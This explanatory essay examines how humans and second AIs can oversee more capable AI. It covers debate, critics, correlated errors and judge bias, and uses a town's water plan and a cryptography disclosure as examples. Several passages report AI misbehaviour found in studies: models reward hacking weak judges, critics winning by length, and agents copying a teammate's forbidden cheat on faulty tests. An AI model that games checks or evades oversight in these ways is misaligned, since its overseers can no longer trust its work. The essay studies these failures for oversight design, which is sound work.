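In early December 2026, AI companies followed something close to the learned intermediary doctrine, though no court required it. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The statement names no algorithm, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers.

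The public heard about this in pieces. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms in current use. He would not identify the algorithms but saw no immediate threat. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The companies issued their statement on 5 December. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe the week before it as one of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

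Keeping details from the public is better justified here than it is for drugs, because a published attack can help criminals and hostile states, while a leaflet about blood clots doesn't cause clots. Secrecy protects the public by giving organisations time to replace the weak algorithms before attackers know where to look. Most people also don't need to understand the problem to be protected from it. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and that people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything.

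People lost the chance to weigh the risk for themselves. A clinic that must keep genetic records private for fifty years might want to know whether the algorithm protecting them is weak, since a thief could copy the encrypted files today and decrypt them later. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) urges organisations to keep pace with faster changes in cryptography. They can do that without knowing which algorithm is weak, but a small firm that can afford to replace only one system next year still won't know which one to choose.

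Outsiders also can't judge whether the experts are moving fast enough. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the weaknesses, have moved their switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is still the end of 2030. There may be good reasons for the difference, but people who don't know the algorithm can't assess them.

The NSA isn't wholly independent either. It protects American networks, but it also intercepts foreign communications and could benefit from a weakness that other countries haven't fixed. It issued a public warning, and nothing in the statements suggests that it delayed. But outsiders can't check how long officials waited, because the companies are withholding the discovery dates.

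In July Anthropic had handled less dangerous findings openly. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack was extremely easy to verify, since anyone could run the code against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result was harder to check. Any cryptographer could try to verify the July findings and explain them to the public, but in December only people whom the companies and governments trusted could do so. The companies could restore some of the public's choice of experts by promising to publish the algorithms and dates once most systems have switched.

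### Which jobs can a human expert still do?

A human expert can still be a good gatekeeper if she has a test that doesn't depend on the AI, such as a proof checker, an attack she can run herself or an outside laboratory's measurement of lead. Even without such a test, she can be useful if refusing does little harm and a mistake would be catastrophic. She is a poor choice for approving a stream of recommendations that are nearly all correct, because she will probably miss most of the few errors and may reject a larger number of good answers. In that case, she would do better to set limits on what the AI may do and thoroughly investigate a sample of its decisions.

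Human translators have done well so far, at least in mathematics, but the results were close to their own fields and they had time to work on them. A translator who doesn't understand the result can only repeat the AI's summary in a more trustworthy voice. The council could test for this by asking the chemist questions the summary doesn't cover, such as what would happen to the lead if the river became more acidic. She could write down her answers before a laboratory tested them. If she were often wrong, the council would know not to rely on her explanations.

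Selection depends less on outperforming the AI. The council doesn't need a superhuman judge to decide whether lead in 400 houses matters more than a higher water bill, and it can dismiss a chemist whose priorities it dislikes. She has time to read 40 consequences and can choose reasonably among them. But the AI wrote the list, and she can't choose a consequence she has never heard of. To find out what the AI left off, she would need help from someone who can search as widely as it did, and that might have to be another AI.

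## Can another AI be the intermediary?

A second AI could read the plan for the town's water, search the records for consequences that the first AI left off its list, and tell the chemist or the council what it found. It could also keep up with 1,440 dose changes a day. But the council understands the second AI no better than the first, so it needs a way to judge the second one's advice. Researchers in scalable oversight, who study how weaker judges can supervise more capable systems, have proposed several designs.

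### One adviser, a critic or two opponents

In the simplest design, which researchers call consultancy, a single AI gives advice and answers questions about it, and a person decides. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people already do this when they decide whether to accept one chatbot's answer. The weakness is that the person hears only one side. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes conversations in which an AI argued for either a true or a false claim. When listeners had little confidence in their own answers, false claims were as persuasive as true ones. The same could happen to the council, since few of its members would be confident about the chemistry of lead.

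A critic is a second AI that looks for flaws in the first one's plan. It might object that the plan lists lead pipes in 400 houses when an old survey found them in 700. The chemist can check the survey without understanding the rest of the plan. But critics also raise false alarms, and somebody has to work out which objections are sound.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed letting the first AI reply. Two equally capable AIs answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to have thought of passports, because one side's win is the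 other's loss, so each debater gains by mentioning whatever hurts the other side.

The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Counting prime numbers shows how this could work. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that half in two, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge can check whether that number is prime without counting the others.

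Irving and his co-authors mainly wanted to use debate to train AI. A system that learns to expect a skilled opponent should learn to answer honestly, and people could then use its answers without a debate each time. The council could also hold a debate before each big decision, which would be closer to having an intermediary.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob wins the argument about primes because he can tell which half is wrong. Suppose instead that Alice claims a very large number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factors. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, so Bob knows that at least one of her ten claims is false. But finding the factors of such a number can take impossibly long, so he can't tell which claim is false. If he guesses, he will probably dispute a true one.

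Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has arisen in experiments as well as in theory. It could also affect the water plan. The AI might divide its case into thousands of chemical reactions that each seem harmless, and an honest critic might have good reason to think one of them was dangerous but be unable to find it.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, still breaks her argument into smaller claims, but Bob, the estimator, now only says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. The larger his error, the more she gains if she has the direction right and the more she loses if she has it wrong.

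In a simplified version with one round and ten claims, one claim is false and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says his figure is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so on average she gains nothing. Bob can also say that exactly one of the ten claims is false, and so reject the argument without finding the flaw.

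The protocol assumes that people can correctly answer the smallest questions, where the debate ends, and that training leads both AIs to play well. An honest prover can then win if two further conditions hold:

- The AI can correctly answer every smaller claim in its argument.
- The argument is "stable", meaning that small changes in the probabilities of individual claims make little difference to the conclusion. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to erase the majority. An argument that collapses when any one step fails is the least stable kind.

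An honest estimator can match a dishonest prover on average even if the argument is unstable. The protocol therefore errs towards rejecting arguments, including some true ones, and the town would keep its chlorine. Three of the authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator needs only somewhat more computing than its opponent, but their bound rises steeply with the number of claims at each step. One factor in the bound is 128 for two claims and about 10.7 billion for ten, so each step of an argument has to have only a few claims.

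### What happened when researchers tried it

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked questions about science-fiction stories that the judges were not allowed to read. The AI advisers and debaters had read them and could quote passages, which software checked against the text. The single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. This is how often judges chose the right one:

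| Judges | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

AI judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. This is encouraging, but the judges could have answered the questions themselves if they had read the story. The chemist, by contrast, could read the AI's whole plan and still not understand it.

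*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) came closer to her problem by adding tasks such as mathematics and coding, in which a weaker AI judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat a single adviser on all nine tasks. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. When a single adviser chose which answer to defend, judges believed it as readily when it was wrong as when it was right.

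The gap in ability between judge and debater matters too. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this gap in Elo points, the units of a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. They modelled a chain in which each trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. With debate as the oversight method, the whole chain succeeded 51.7% of the time across a 400-point gap, and less often for stronger systems. A superhuman AI could be much more than 400 points ahead of the people it served.

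*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps to explain why results have been so mixed. In its version of debate, one AI solves a coding problem or puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker AI judge decides whether the solution is right. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge summarised the critic's objections instead of checking them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

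People may be better judges of debates than weaker AIs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on 10 little-known scientific topics, chosen so that about half the people began with a mistaken belief. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy changed little when people questioned a single adviser (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Results for AI judges varied by model. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

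An accuracy of 57.6% is still close to a coin toss, and hardly enough for the council to change its water supply. Combining several people's votes after they had read a debate did somewhat better, at 62.5%. But *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one, and that people are prone to bias even in professional settings. A less combative format might help the weakest judges, who did 6.3% better in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) when two AI advisers worked through their disagreements together than when the advisers debated. Stronger judges did slightly worse with collaboration.

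The best recent evidence for debate comes from training. An AI trained on a weaker judge's marks may learn to please the judge instead of solving the problem, a form of reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI as the judge. Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as the judge's marks rose. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. But critics learned to win by writing at length until the researchers limited them to 150 words or fewer. The town can't limit every critique that way, because a real danger may take more than 150 words to explain.

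### Does a second AI make the same mistakes?

Courts trust doctors partly because they are independent of the drug's maker. An AI intermediary could be honest and still fail the council if it overlooks the same dangers as the AI it is checking. Suppose the first AI misses the flaws in 1,000 of its plans, and the second normally catches 90% of flaws. If their blind spots are unrelated, 100 flawed plans get through. If the second AI shares the first one's blind spot in half the cases and catches 90% of the rest, 550 get through.

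Real models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would probably agree more than a third of the time too. But the overlap was larger among more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

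According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If the models are equally accurate, averaging three forecasts with that correlation is about as useful as averaging 1.2 independent ones. With a hundred such models, the figure would rise only to 1.3. Juries of AI judges have the same problem. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three scored 89.61%, only slightly more than the best single judge's 89.55%, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

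AI judges also favour answers like their own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark other models' answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, one judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the judges' bias towards their own answers.

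Kim and colleagues found a related problem. An AI judge tended to underrate models more accurate than itself, because it could not give credit for correct answers to questions it had got wrong itself. A weaker AI reviewing the town's plans might therefore reject many good ones, as a careful human reviewer might.

These findings are a good reason to choose an intermediary that makes different mistakes from the first AI, as well as an accurate one. The council could give both AIs a few hundred old water plans whose results it already knows and count how often they miss the same flaw. A slightly less accurate reviewer that fails on different plans may catch more of the first AI's mistakes. But this test covers only the kinds of mistakes found in old plans, and a plan that uses the new treatment may contain a new kind.

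### Learning from a bad example

Two AIs can also become less independent by working together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Agents could honestly fail the test or report it, or they could cheat by passing it in a way the instructions forbade. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat and labelled it as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated.

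Models differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Its record is a poor reason to rely on one company's models, because Vaid notes another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The agents in these experiments were workers with a task to finish, and the faulty test was in their way. An AI that only reviewed their code did much better, approving 1 of 172 cheats. This supports using an AI as a gatekeeper if it has no task of its own to finish. But 34% of the workers who saw those cheats in the record still cheated, even though the reviewer had rejected nearly all of the earlier attempts. Rejecting one bad plan may not prevent the next if the system that writes the plans can see what others have tried.

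Warnings worked best when they came early. After an honest teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not say whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% if it had already been accepted. The town's reviewer should therefore examine a plan before anyone marks it as approved, and should not see how earlier reviewers voted. The reviewer would lose some useful history, but the chemist could supply the relevant facts without revealing the votes.

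### When the same company builds both

If one company supplied both the town's AI and the reviewer, that would be a bit like a drug maker's sales representative acting as the patient's doctor. The representative may know the drug well and be sincere, but the drug maker trained him and profits when patients take the drug. Parke-Davis's representatives played down the danger of chloramphenicol even though the company's written warnings mentioned it.

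The comparison is imperfect because an AI reviewer doesn't earn a commission. But its developer decides what to train it to notice, and a reviewer that rejects too many of the company's plans hurts its business. Using a reviewer from another developer would remove much of this conflict, but it would do less to prevent shared mistakes. In the data that Kim and colleagues analysed, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only 2 to 7 percentage points, and most of the overlap remained between models from different companies.

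A developer can also know things about its own AI that no outsider can, such as what it learned from and how it failed in private tests. Drug makers have the same advantage with their drugs. The town should require the developer to run its own checks and still get its reviewer from someone else.

### Who answers for an AI intermediary?

A careless doctor can lose his licence or his savings, but an AI has neither, so any penalty has to fall on a person or a company. Several recent proposals borrow from the law on fiduciaries, who are legally required to put someone else's interests before their own. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) uses the doctor as an example of a fiduciary, because he has expertise that the patient lacks and he could take advantage of her.

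*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) proposes four duties for developers of AI assistants: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Loyalty would bar a developer from putting engagement or profit ahead of users' welfare. Care would require it to investigate risks instead of waiting for complaints. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) derives a similar duty of loyalty from agency law, which governs people who act on others' behalf.

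Loyalty is probably the easiest of these duties to enforce. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that a company deploying an AI routinely adds its own instructions, which may be secret and may conflict with what the user wants. If the town's reviewer had instructions to prefer its maker's pumps, a court could read them and find a breach without understanding any chemistry. The council could also ask to see the instructions before signing a contract.

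A duty of care would help less because a developer, like the chemist, could be as careful as its competent rivals and still miss the danger. The council could instead require the developer to pay a fixed sum if lead at any tap rose above the level its reviewer had approved, whoever was to blame. This would give the developer a reason to admit when the reviewer is unsure. The payment would work badly for cancers that appear over thirty years, because nobody could easily trace them to the water and the company might have closed.

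The first AI's developer may also argue that it met its duty by disclosing the risks to the reviewer, as a drug company does by warning a doctor. Section 6(d) offers little support for this argument, because an AI reviewer is not a health-care provider and a water plan is not a drug. *Webb*, the asbestos case, is more relevant, but the developer would find it hard to show that it reasonably relied on the reviewer if it had never tested it, and even harder if it had built the reviewer itself.

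### Who checks the checker?

If the council needs a second AI because it can't judge the first, it may need a third to judge the second. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that this regress never ends, because an overseer weaker than the AI it watches must have blind spots, and one as capable is just as hard to verify. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that if a trustworthy checker has to match the intelligence of the untrusted AI, there seems little reason to use the untrusted one.

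The first argument shows that no method can verify every possible AI, but not how often a particular reviewer would fail on the town's plans. Patients rely on doctors without proof that every doctor will always be right. The regress still matters in practice because errors accumulate. If each AI in a chain of five has a 90% chance of properly checking the next, the whole chain works only about 59% of the time.

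One reply is that a checker can be weaker than the AI it checks if people understand the checker better. Kenton and Janzer's team used a judge that could solve only 67% of the mathematics problems by itself, yet with a critic's help it trained a model that solved nearly 75%. However, the critic was the stronger model in a second role, so the weaker model did not do the checking alone.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a different kind of checker, called a Scientist AI, that would explain the world and estimate probabilities but have no goals of its own. Before a more powerful AI acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm and block the action if that chance was too high. Without goals, it would have no reason to side with the other AI. It could still misjudge the risk, and Bengio and colleagues say more research is needed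 on whether such a guardrail would be safe if the other AI hid its goals.

The regress can also end in something a person can check directly. The argument about primes ends with one number, and software can check a mathematical proof in simple steps. In the town, the reviewer could be required to end each objection with a measurement that an outside laboratory can make, such as the lead levels in ten particular kitchens after a week. The chemist could also add flaws she understands to old plans and count how many the reviewer finds. If it missed a third of them, she would know not to rely on a plan just because the reviewer had no objections.

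Some of the best checkers may not need to be AIs. A meter that switches the town back to chlorine when lead passes a set level doesn't need any information about the four additives, and a plumber can test it in an afternoon. But the meter can't predict whether the mixture will prevent 12 cases of cancer or cause 50. For that prediction, the council would have to trust an AI it can't fully check, or do without the new treatment.
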